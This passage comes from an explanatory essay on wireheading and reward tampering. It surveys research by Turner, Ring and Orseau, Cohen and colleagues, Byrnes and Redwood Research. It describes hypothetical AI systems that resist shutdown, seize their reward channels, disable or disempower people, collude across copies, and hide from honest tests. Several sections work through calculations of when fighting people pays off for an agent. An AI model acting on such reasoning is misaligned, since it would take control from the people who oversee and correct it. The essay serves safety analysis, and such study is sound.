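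Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button, and could seize it and press it all day. Turner doubts that it would, because its decisions come from the computations that training has strengthened, and those are about rubbish. The robot can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, which doesn't appeal to a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish. It might even avoid the button for that reason, much as the realistic chess player refuses to type the command.

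Turner denies that we can predict a trained network's goals from the results about AIXI. His argument doesn't challenge the results themselves, and he doesn't claim that reward-seekers are impossible.

One reply to Turner is that some systems learn to predict reward and then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Their designers made reward the planner's goal, so Turner's account of the button doesn't apply to the planning step.

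A different reply is to consider which motives training would select, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research do in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). A system that wants reward will work out what each grader rewards and supply it, so it scores well across many tasks, even when the grader rewards something the designers didn't intend. A robot that cares only about rubbish loses points whenever the score depends on something else. Training on a wide range of imperfectly graded tasks could therefore favour the reward-seeker. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that training must produce one. A system with some other long-term aim could score just as well by seeking reward as a means to that aim, and so could a system with a combination of narrower motives, so training results alone wouldn't show which kind of system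 had been produced.

Turner's example also depends on the robot not having pressed the button early in training. If it had pressed the button by accident and received reward, training would have reinforced the pressing. Africa and Ting's self-grading models are close to this case, because they set their own reward with every grade they wrote. Their inflated grades show that training can teach a model to tamper when it always has the opportunity. They don't show that the models wanted reward, because a habit of giving high marks would produce the same grades. Determining whether today's most capable models have come to want high scores requires evidence about their behaviour.

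I think Turner is right that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce a desire for reward, and that this greatly weakens the claim that the theorem covers every superintelligence. His argument is less reassuring about systems trained on thousands of tasks with graders they can fool. It also leaves open whether a simulated world would satisfy an agent. A robot that cares about rubbish might care about actual rubbish, or it might respond to anything its network classifies as rubbish, which a simulation could supply endlessly.

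### Which world counts as the real one

Suppose training or careful design has produced an agent with a goal about real paperclips. It still has to decide which of its models describes reality. In one model, there is a desk with 100 paperclips on it, while in another, a computer is feeding the agent pictures of such a desk. If the computer is good enough, the two models predict exactly the same observations, so the agent can't tell which is true by looking.

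The agent can then choose between the models only by its prior beliefs. Under AIXI's prior, a model that takes 10 more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If describing the computer as well as the desk takes 10 extra bits, the agent treats the desk as real. But a program that computes one small room might be shorter than one that computes a whole universe containing that room, and then the agent would favor the simulation. An agent that accepted this reasoning could conclude that it was already in a simulation.

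Entering a simulation on purpose is an easier case if the agent remembers doing it. Its history then includes the switch, so an agent with a sensible model will treat the paperclips it sees afterwards as simulated. If the simulation erased that memory, the agent might think they were real. But an agent that judges the future by its present beliefs could foresee this mistake before entering, and wouldn't count the simulated paperclips toward its goal. Everitt and colleagues find that such an agent may have a reason to preserve the model it uses to interpret the world, just as the realistic agent preserves its utility function. For example, if one model represents "90% sure" as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement represents it as (0.1, 0.9), a reward function that depends on those numbers will start rewarding the opposite of what it did before.

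Their analysis of Hibbard's idea adds two conditions. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is really going. In the diamond grid they do, because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear its lens again after covering it. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model trained to predict what the agent will see.

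Once an agent enters a simulation with no way out, its observations no longer depend on the outside world, so representing that world doesn't help a model trained only to predict them. The model could leave out the real paperclips, and the reward function would then count only simulated ones. An agent that planned with such a model might see nothing wrong with entering the simulation.

The utility function could instead read the agent's entire record of actions and observations, as in a version of AIXI that *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* describes. It could then give no reward for anything after the agent entered the simulation. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably achieves the goal. In their diamond grid, it rewards the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the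 right moves that precisely could program them directly, without a reward function.

All of this assumes that simulated paperclips don't count. Designers might not specify whether they do, or a system might settle the question in training, and the question is harder for "happy person" or "interesting discovery" than for "paperclip". If the goal covers simulated things as well, the middle row of the table changes from 0 to 0.99 for the agent that wants 100 paperclips to exist. That agent now enters the simulation because it is an easier way to get what it wants, without deceiving itself or tampering with anything. Bach predicted the same behaviour, though for a different reason.

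How far it then withdraws from the outside world depends on whether the goal has a limit. An agent that wants a hundred simulated paperclips needs very little memory, but one that wants as many as possible will want more computers to hold them, and more energy and materials to build and run those computers. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* imagines a chess-playing AI that fills the universe with machines that simulate the last move of a game.

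## Why a self-rewarding system might still defend itself against people

A chess-playing AI whose goal is ever more simulated games needs ever more hardware. A system whose reward has a fixed maximum seems to need much less, because more computers can't raise the reward once the system has set it to the maximum. But people could still switch the system off or undo its tampering. Ring and Orseau deal with this risk in the second half of their paper, where the agent can die.

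### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In this version of the model, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code inside the inner environment, where the world can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. At each step the agent now also proposes its own next code, but the environment determines which code actually runs. The agent dies, in effect, when the environment replaces its code with something that no longer pursues its utility function. If a technician installed a corrected program in the office cleaning robot, the old agent would be dead even though the robot kept cleaning.

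For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent. They claim in Statement 6 that, under two special conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

One condition is that only two programs can ever run: the agent's original code and a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and makes the box report a reward of 0. The other is that the agent still receives the inner environment's full output, including the true reward, alongside the false reward from the box, so it can cheat and still observe the world.

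While its original code runs, the optimal agent has the box report a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. The two agents have the same utilities and horizon, so they rank every plan in the same order.

When the agent couldn't die, ordinary actions were all equally good for it. Now that it can, an action that leaves its code exposed is worse than one that protects it. The agent may have no interest in the outside world for its own sake, but it has a strong interest in anything that could change its code, including people.

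The argument depends heavily on the simpleton condition. Suppose people replaced the agent with a different program that also kept the box reporting 1. The reward would continue without the original code, so the two utility functions would no longer match. The agent would have no reason to resist, because it values its own code only as a way of getting the reward. In practice, though, people who replace a robot that has stopped cleaning want one that cleans, so they would be unlikely to leave the false reward in place.

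Statement 6 also covers only an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave the same way eventually, but they don't prove it. Their Statement 5 shows how a learning survival agent could go wrong in an environment that deletes its program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it never finds out if the action later becomes safe. By the same reasoning, an agent that once lost its code after letting people near it might keep treating them as dangerous long after they stopped being a threat.

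### Agents that cannot watch for danger while they cheat

While the goal-seeking agent has the box show it a finished bridge, it can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe state first and use the box there, or to pursue its goal honestly. If honest work is dangerous, it may prefer the box. They suggest it could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment.

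What this means for people also depends on how long the agent needs to be safe. The bridge agent's goal can be achieved only once, so if two observations are enough to fake the bridge, it needs safety for two steps and then has nothing left to protect. An agent that collects reward at every step needs safety for as long as it counts reward.

The prediction-seeking agent does have a reason to survive for a long time. Ring and Orseau give it a different simpleton, which makes the box pass on the true observations. In a complicated world that would mean many wrong predictions, while the original agent can feed itself a sequence it always predicts correctly. The optimal version therefore behaves much like a survival agent. A learning version faces a dilemma, because it has to look at the world to spot dangers, but looking causes the prediction errors it is meant to avoid. Ring and Orseau think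 it may find the box quite appealing anyway. If it stays in the box, it could fail to notice somebody coming to unplug it.

The knowledge-seeking agent cannot get unlimited utility from the box, but it too has to protect its code, since a simpleton would not choose informative experiments. Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 7 that it is still not just a survival agent. They argue this using a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. If a simpleton replaces this agent and sees only a predictable 0, there are no more surprises, so the agent must survive to get any utility. The threat of death makes it more cautious, but it still has to look for surprises in the world because survival doesn't guarantee them.

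### How much safety is worth to the agent

Statement 6 shows that the agent prefers to survive, but not how much it would do to survive. A simple calculation helps here. Suppose an agent has set its reward to 1 per step, and let $h$ be the chance at each step that somebody cuts it off permanently. As before, $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The agent gets 1 now, and with probability $1-h$ it reaches the next step with the same prospects. Its expected total $V$ therefore satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma(1-h)V$, which gives

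$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

| Chance of a cut-off at each step | Value when $\gamma = 0.999$ | Value when $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

A 1% chance of being cut off at each step reduces the agent's expected value by about nine tenths when $\gamma$ is 0.999, but by only about 8% when $\gamma$ is 0.9, because the agent then gives little weight to the steps it would lose.

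Suppose the agent can make a single, instant attempt to remove the threat for good, and that failure would end its reward. At a risk of 1% per step, the patient agent gains from trying if its chance of success is above about 9%, while the impatient one needs a chance of about 92%. The patient agent would also give up all its reward for up to 216 steps, still running the 1% risk at each step, if it would be completely safe afterwards. The impatient agent wouldn't give up even one step's reward, so short horizons are a possible safeguard.

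But people who pose less of a threat also give the agent less reason to fight. If the patient agent's risk is already down to one in a million per step, removing the rest is worth only about one extra step of reward. Risking everything for that would make sense only if its chance of success were above 99.9%. A very capable system, though, may be able to remove the remaining risk safely and without losing any reward, in which case even a tiny gain would be reason enough to act.

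Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, makes the same point without the numbers in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a superintelligence that had wireheaded itself would still have reason to acquire resources, both to make its reward last longer and to guard against interruptions. He calls the general pattern "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns more and more of its surroundings into infrastructure for a goal that sounds harmless. A wireheaded system could benefit from spare hardware in case a machine failed, its own power supply in case people turned off the grid, and defences for both.

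Bostrom's argument applies his broader claim that agents with very different goals would value survival as a means to those goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) develops a version of this claim in which people's power to override a system makes almost any goal the system treats as settled harder to achieve. Clark discusses an objection by the philosopher Gallow, who argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have certain biases, but that we shouldn't consider it more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. Clark replies that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever biases random desires would produce.

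Gallow's objection has less force against a wireheaded system, because its desires are not random. It wants reward at every future step, and it can't get that after people shut it down. But Clark concedes that an incentive alone isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, since the size of the incentive matters too. He also points out that an agent could respond to the threat of an override by removing people, obeying them, making itself indispensable or influencing them, depending on the drawbacks of each option. An agent could keep everyone alive and comfortable while making sure that nobody ever switched it off, which would leave people safe in one sense but no longer in control.

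### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's six assumptions

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gives the fullest argument that a reward-maximising agent would end up fighting people for resources. Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions and several objections in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

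The paper describes a hypothetical magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Because the number is a perfect measure, designers don't have to worry about choosing a bad one. But the number still has to reach the agent through a physical reward channel.

Two explanations fit every reward the agent has received so far. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, and under the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. An agent that believed the distal model would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal model would try to control what the camera records.

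Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what scores points.

The main objection, which Turner makes in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that training can produce a system that cares about its task and not about reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a model of the world to plan with. Cohen answers the objection without using the word "reward". An agent that has to learn on the job what counts as success must treat some observation as evidence of success, such as a game score or a user saying "perfect, that's great". It can then interfere with that observation.

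This answer works well for an agent still learning what its goal is, but less well for Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, which already cares about rubbish when its training ends. Cohen accepts that a system built for a narrow task might never need to think about the source of its reward, but he doubts that any system could get far more reward than people can without trying to get reward.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to that. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only through real lives. For example, it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system in simulated situations, including ones that had never happened, and correct whatever failed to earn reward. That would increase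 the pressure towards reward-seeking, though it doesn't show that the pressure would always succeed.

Assumption 2 is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it thought one explanation was a billion times likelier than the other and cared about only five more rewards, it wouldn't bother to test them. If both were plausible and it expected to go on acting for years, a test that took little effort would be worthwhile. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates this assumption and might be safe for that reason. He still expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent it.

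Assumption 3 is that the agent doesn't initially consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen thinks this would be false for an agent that only plays chess, because the distal model, "I get reward for winning", is much simpler than a proximal model that includes a planet, a computer and a program that evaluates chess games. But an agent that does a wide range of work in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

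One of the interviewers suggested training the agent out of the proximal model by holding paper in front of the camera a few times and signalling that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly longer version of the model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody gives that signal. He thought that enough such additions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and wanted people to look into it. The argument therefore has a gap, because whether this assumption holds depends partly on how people train the agent.

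Assumption 4 is that the agent can test the two models with little effort. It could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. The agent would then try to maximise the number the camera records. A chess program that can only move pieces would struggle to set up such an experiment, but a system with many ways of acting on the world probably wouldn't.

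A tampering agent becomes dangerous under the last two assumptions. Assumption 5 is that an agent with enough ways of acting could probably take over the world, and Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. Cohen and Hutter describe the result in The Decoder. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling people could all damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce those risks. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth to fortify its camera.

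Fin, a host of Hear This Idea, objected to this, essentially as Bach did, that changing a line of your own code must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen didn't dispute that, but replied that an agent that only changed its code would expect people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To keep getting reward for a long time, it would also have to stop people from interfering.

This is a good answer to Bach if the agent counts reward far into the future. Cohen says an agent that couldn't take over would do badly by trying anything that looked bad, since people would turn it off. So an agent that behaved well while it was weak might behave very differently once it could take over.

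The claim about every joule is harder to accept than the claim about self-defence. Fin asked whether the agent would weigh the downsides of all this protection. Cohen said it isn't clear how to build a dislike of spending energy into an agent that simply maximises reward, and that it would act to cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. But gathering energy can create new risks, such as provoking people or other AIs, and the agent would keep expanding only while each step removed more risk than it added. Under Assumption 6, the agent would win any conflict, so each step probably would. Against opponents it wasn't sure of beating, it might prefer to build fewer defences and agree to a truce.

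Cohen doubts that other AI systems would protect people from a reward-maximising agent if they also maximised reward. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them permanently, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could also cooperate, because one asteroid defence would protect both their reward channels. If designers rewarded one agent for the other's failure, he thinks the standoff would be unstable, since a mistake by either agent could give the other a lasting advantage. These arguments assume that the other systems seek reward and trust the offer. A system with a goal about the world, such as keeping people in control, would have a reason to refuse.

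### When people hold the reward button

In *Reward button alignment*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines connecting an AI's reward function to a physical button on a wall, so that its reward depends on a person pressing the button. The AI works somewhat like a brain, in that it plans with a model of the world and has a learned sense of which situations are good. After it has learned a lot about the world, its developers turn off any competing drives and press the button a few times while it watches on video. Because each press comes just before the reward, the AI learns to want people to press the button, much as somebody who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it.

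At first, people could get a lot of useful work out of an AI that wants its reward button pressed. Byrnes describes giving the AI \$100,000 and promising to press the button if it turns the money into \$1 billion. The owner would wait a year before pressing it, to check for crimes and other trickery. As long as the AI trusted the owner and couldn't get at the button any other way, honest work would be its best plan.

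Byrnes still calls it a terrible plan, because it works only until the AI can manipulate people or seize the button. He is unsure what the AI would do then. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity, if it could, to stop anyone from interfering. If it needed a human to press the button, it might instead keep people alive and eager to do so. Either way, people with any real power could destroy the button, so the AI would have a reason to take that power away.

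A commenter on the essay points out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. An AI might likewise see its craving as foreign and remove it, or come to want something only loosely related to the button. Someone replied that people want to quit because they have other desires that compete with the drug, whereas Byrnes's AI has had those turned off. This answers the point about quitting, but it's less convincing as a reason the AI wouldn't come to crave something else. Byrnes says it is always hard to predict how a learned sense of what is good will extend to new situations.

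A safer way of delivering reward might delay the conflict. Byrnes quotes a proposal from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to reward an AI with secret numerical keys. The AI couldn't fake the keys by wireheading, and its owners would destroy them if it tried to steal them. The first key would provide 99% of the utility the AI could ever get, and the second would provide 99% of what was left. All the keys after the first would add so little utility that a long-term plot wouldn't be worth much extra risk of losing the next key.

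Bostrom saw a weakness in this too, because the AI might doubt that people would hand over the keys. They could change their minds, demand more work or become incapacitated. If those risks seemed greater than the risks of stealing the keys, the AI would do better to steal them. Byrnes adds that nobody today knows how to give an AI a utility function that precise, and thinks the keys would be only slightly better than a button on a wall. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* also proposes satisfying some of an AI's preferences, but mainly concerns systems that can't yet plausibly disempower their developers.

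Byrnes also considers having one copy of the AI propose safety plans and another criticise them, with human overseers pressing the button for whichever copy is more convincing. Like Cohen, he expects the copies to cooperate against the overseers, since both would gain from controlling the buttons.

Byrnes's last modification is to hide the button. The AI would send an email, its developers would pause it while they scored the email, and the reward would arrive as soon as it started running again. From the AI's point of view, the reward would come directly from sending a good email, so there would be no button to want. Byrnes still expects such an AI to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gain power.

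## When a self-rewarding system might leave people alone

Cohen and Byrnes both describe a system that values reward far into the future and never has enough of it. A system that lacks either trait might not find it worthwhile to fight people.

### How far ahead the system counts

Suppose a system has set its reward to 1 per step, and at each step there is a 0.001 chance that people cut it off permanently. It can leave them alone, or it can spend 20 steps trying to disable them, earning nothing during that time. The attempt has a 5% chance of failing and ending the system's reward, but success removes the risk completely. For simplicity, assume that nobody cuts the system off during the attempt, and that it values every step equally up to a horizon of $N$ steps and ignores later steps.

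Leaving people alone is then worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} 0.999^k = \frac{1 - 0.999^N}{0.001},$$

and trying to disable them is worth $0.95\,(N-20)$.

| Horizon in steps | Leave people alone | Try to disable them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 76 |
| 266 | 234 | 234 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 931 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,480 |

Over 100 steps, the risk from people reduces the system's reward by only about 5 steps' worth, much less than the 20 steps it would take to get rid of them. Over 10,000 steps, people will almost certainly cut it off at some point, so the system does better by giving up 20 steps to remove them. The two options are about equal at 266 steps.

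That break-even point depends on how good the system is at disabling people. If it needed only one step and failed once in a thousand attempts, the break-even point would fall to about 47 steps. If it could disable people instantly and without risk, it would gain from doing so with any horizon longer than one step. A short horizon is therefore much better protection against a moderately capable system than against a superintelligence.

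### Reward that stops mattering

Limiting the total reward might help, but limiting the reward at each step doesn't, because the system in the example already has a maximum of 1 per step. Suppose the system wants a total of 10 units, and places no value on getting fewer and no extra value on getting more. Its probability of getting all 10 is about 0.99 if it leaves people alone and 0.95 if it tries to disable them first. It will therefore leave them alone, even if it could otherwise collect reward for 10,000 steps. Once it has its 10 units, it has no further reward to protect.

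If it wanted 1,000 units, though, it would have about a 0.37 chance of getting them by leaving people alone and still a 0.95 chance by trying to disable them. The limit only helps if the system can reach it before people are likely to interfere.

*Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* suggests a stricter limit, with an agent that values only rewards of exactly 0 or 1. When making decisions, the agent would treat any other reward as 0, so a reward of a million would be no better than failure. A reward function that returns only 0 or 1 would not be enough by itself, because the agent could rewrite it to return a million.

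This agent would still want to raise its chance of getting the reward of 1. According to the proposal, it would leave its reward function alone if people made taking over that function dangerous enough and the alternative safe enough. People may be able to do this with a system they can defeat, but they might not be able to make a takeover dangerous at all for a superintelligence.

### Aims that end with the episode

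For a trained system, the horizon may depend on what it regards as its episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 analysis by Alex Mallen, points out that an episode may be shorter or longer than a single transcript. If developers train a model to check its own answers and reward the checking separately, the check is a separate episode. If they give one reward for work spread over many transcripts, all of that work is one episode.

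A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode gains from disabling people only if it can do so before the episode ends. In Mallen's example, an AI that gets its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower humanity first. But an AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode might have plenty of time. The danger depends on how long the AI believes the episode is once it can do serious harm.

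Developers could try to keep episodes short by assigning smaller jobs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later piece by Mallen, compares telling one AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with giving many separate AIs narrow tasks and small budgets. The narrow tasks leave less room for an ambitious plan, but the separate AIs would also coordinate less well, like departments in a bureaucracy.

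Commercial pressure may push the other way. Companies that get sloppy work from an AI have a reason to keep training it while it is in use. If they score each action by how much it helps the whole deployment succeed, the AI may come to treat the deployment as one episode.

It is also unclear what this kind of reward-seeker would do when nobody is training it and there is no reward to get. Mallen thinks it might act as though it were still in training, or fall back on its other motives. It might also start to think about what it really wants, which would make its behaviour harder to predict. Training it on short episodes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have a short horizon afterwards.

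### Copies that don't share a goal

Two copies of a reward-seeking AI may have different goals, because each wants reward for its own episode and gets nothing from the other's success, whereas two copies of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible share a goal. A takeover that needs thousands of copies to work together would be harder to organise if none of them cared about the others' rewards.

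Mallen considers an even more selfish system, which cares only about the action it is taking now. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action at step $t$ in proportion to its return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before. Training could therefore produce a system that seeks the return on each action separately. In the usual training of language models, a single reward comes at the end and every action in the episode shares it, so this system would work just like one that wants reward for the whole episode. It would be as useful, but it might be less likely to take over, because a takeover would almost certainly need more than one action.

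The actions would also have trouble cooperating. Whichever action finally gained control of the reward system would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier ones that helped. Each earlier action would run its own risk of getting caught, while the benefits of a takeover might go to all of them, so some might leave the risk to the others.

Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring. After a takeover, rewarding every action and every copy that had helped would take almost no resources, so even slight concern for the others would be enough to make the copies cooperate. A single copy with larger ambitions could also offer the rest reward in return for their help. This is close to what Cohen and Byrnes expect of their reward-maximising agents, and it suggests separate goals might delay a takeover by capable systems but wouldn't reliably prevent one.

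### Noticing the problem and making it worse

Another advantage of a reward-seeker with a short horizon is that people may notice it early. It can't wait years for a perfect opportunity, because the current episode is its only chance to get what it wants. It also may not care if people catch it after it has received its reward. Mallen therefore expects developers to see strong signs that something is wrong before such systems become dangerous, although they might not be able to tell that reward-seeking is the cause.

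Developers can look for it with what Mallen calls an honest test. They put the AI in an isolated environment where it can wirehead harmlessly, truthfully offer it full control over its own training, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it.

However, the AI might not believe the offer, because developers could interrupt it as soon as it misbehaved and train it not to do so again, and it can't easily know that they won't. Developers could build a reputation for honesty, but they would also need other evidence. For instance, they could keep a high-quality grading method out of training and later use it to check whether the AI had been cheating on the ordinary grades.

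Developers who find a reward-seeker still need a way to fix it. Training against the behaviour they caught may produce an AI that wants something else, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes honest tests. Mallen is particularly worried about an "influence-seeker", a system that wants to keep influencing what the AI does and will give up reward now to avoid being replaced. In an honest test, it would turn down the maximum reward because accepting would expose it.

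Training might also produce a schemer, which behaves well so it can pursue a long-term goal later. Influence-seekers usually have shorter-term aims than schemers, but both have a reason to hide until no one can remove them. A developer could therefore start with a system that openly grabs reward, train it until it shows no sign of trouble, and end up with one that has much more reason to take over.

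Developers could avoid this by refusing to train against their own warning signs. But if every new model failed the tests, they would have to choose between deploying a model they knew was misaligned, training harder against the signs, and falling behind their competitors. Mallen expects some to risk training harder.

Even without further training, a short-term aim might not last. Mallen argues that if a system mostly wants reward now but also has a weak long-term goal, the long-term goal may come to dominate as the system reflects, because a desire for current reward gives the system little reason to preserve that desire for the future. Reward may also stop making sense as a goal once a system has far more power than it had in training. It's hard to say what "reward on this episode" would mean to a system that could control the entire reward process. This is speculative, but a serious problem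 for any argument that relies on a superintelligence keeping the modest aims of an earlier model.

### Giving the system what it wants

If an AI would be content with something that takes few resources to provide, people could simply give it that. Redwood Research made this case in 2026 and compared such preferences to hunger. Hunger doesn't make people dangerous when they can easily buy food, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. In the same way, an AI that wants a high score may be less likely to seize its reward channel if its developers reliably provide one.

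In Redwood's example, developers find that an AI wouldn't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% risk of getting 0. It wants them to calculate a training update with a reward of 1 but doesn't care whether they use the updated model, so they can calculate one after every task and keep using the old model. They do this unless they catch the AI undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work.

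To find out what would satisfy a real AI, Redwood proposes offering it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives the AI a 99% chance of getting whatever it wants most among the things developers can easily provide, and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. Developers adjust the payment until the AI has no clear preference between the two. The AI then values the payment at 99% of the best thing they could easily provide.

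Let $c$ be the probability it gives to the developers keeping their promise, and let $p$ be its estimate of its chance of taking over successfully. If it wants only things that developers can cheaply provide, and failure would leave it with the neutral outcome, it should cooperate as long as

$$p < 0.99\,c.$$

An AI that is 90% sure of getting what it was promised would need about an 89% chance of success before it tried to take over. If it was only 50% sure, a chance of about 50% would be enough. In the horizon example, if people credibly promised to reduce the risk of a cut-off to one in a million per step, leaving them alone for 10,000 steps would be worth about 9,950, compared with 9,480 for trying to disable them.

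An AI may find the promise hard to believe, since developers control so much of what it sees and learns. It might suspect that they had trained it to trust them, or that they would stop keeping the promise once they no longer needed its help. An overconfident AI might also attack when cooperating was the better choice, for example if it wrongly thought it had a 95% chance of success.

Redwood also warns that satisfying one preference can give more influence to the others. If nine tenths of an AI's motivation was a desire for reward and the rest was a desire for long-term power, giving it plenty of reward would leave it free to concentrate on power. It would still have a reason not to get caught, because getting caught would mean losing its reward, but developers might have been safer leaving it distracted by seeking reward. They would need good evidence that its remaining motives were harmless,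 which is harder to get than evidence that it likes high scores.

A satisfied AI might also do less work. For example, it might give up after its code failed a test for the tenth time, when a less satisfied system would have carried on. Redwood suggests that some extra training might fix this, but training an AI to persist could also make it harder to satisfy.

There is little direct evidence about this. Redwood tried a version of its procedure on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, offering it either a charitable donation or a chance of something it wanted more. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation. A model might answer this way because it has no hidden desire for reward, or because it thinks admitting to one would look bad.

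Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that if flawed training is going to teach an AI to cheat for reward, developers should try to make it cheat out of a mild desire for reward that they can later satisfy. Mallen acknowledges that this could backfire by drawing the AI's attention to cheating or by giving it a more coherent desire for reward than it would otherwise have had.

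Redwood doesn't expect that satisfying AI systems with rewards that are easy to provide will work indefinitely, and says that systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control. At that point, people's promise to keep rewarding a system might be less reliable than whatever it could arrange for itself.

### Wireheading as a safety device

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks from advanced AI, proposes using wireheading to stop an AI that has escaped human control. In one version of his "wireheading bomb", designers leave the reward function exposed in the AI's source code. When the AI becomes able to rewrite itself, it finds the reward function, sets its reward to the maximum and, Turchin hopes, stops. In another version, designers lock the reward function away and keep a secret string of numbers that produces the maximum reward. They could give the string to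 an escaped AI, which would have no reason to refuse it.

Turchin recognises that an AI that knew about the string might neglect everything else to look for it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it might also behave badly on purpose so that people would use the string. After it received the maximum reward, it might create other agents to protect it.

The main objection to using wireheading as a safety device is that the system might resist being switched off. AISafety.info notes that wireheading could be benign if it caused the AI simply to stop, but a system in a high-reward loop that values future reward has more to lose from shutdown than it had before. It has also gained access to its own code, which may make it better at defending itself.

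A 2026 forum proposal is meant to avoid this by removing the system's sense of the future. According to the proposal, a sufficiently capable system would retreat into its own simulations and eventually stop representing any moment after the present, leaving it unable to plan or protect itself. People could check that it was safe by seeing whether it still responded to a sequence of inputs, since a system that was only pretending would have to keep track of the sequence.

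In the formal models, removing a system's sense of the future amounts to setting its horizon function to zero for every future step. The system would then have no reason to defend itself. But while it still cares about future reward, it has a reason to avoid the change, because it can foresee that the change would leave that reward unprotected.

The same reply applies to the suggestion that a wireheaded AI would edit its forecasts until it felt certain of surviving. If it judges the edit using its current forecasts, it can see that feeling safe won't stop anyone from unplugging it.

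The proposal's author concedes that no existing hardware works in the required way. Corrupting a computer's clock would probably crash it, and making each moment feel like a thousand years would only make the system value the next moment more.

Another variation gives the AI an enormous reward for a harmless feat that only a very capable system could perform, such as carving a rude message into Mount Everest. To stop the AI from guarding the message afterwards, designers could make the reward depend on the AI carving the message and then switching itself off. This deals with self-defence better than the other versions, but the AI might spend all its time trying to reach Everest instead of doing useful work. It might also harm people who tried to stop it.

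Suppose one of these devices worked and the AI shut itself down. Its developers would have an expensive system that did nothing, so they would probably fix the flaw and try again. Even developers who aren't worried about a takeover have commercial reasons to make reward channels harder to tamper with. Each new version would be less likely to shut itself down at the first opportunity, until the developers built one that either kept working on the outside world or wireheaded and could stop them from replacing it.

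## Animals and people: brain stimulation and the experience machine

Neuroscientists have let animals and a few patients stimulate the reward systems of their own brains. Unlike the agents in the formal models, these subjects are real learners, and they can get reward without doing anything useful.

### Rats with a lever

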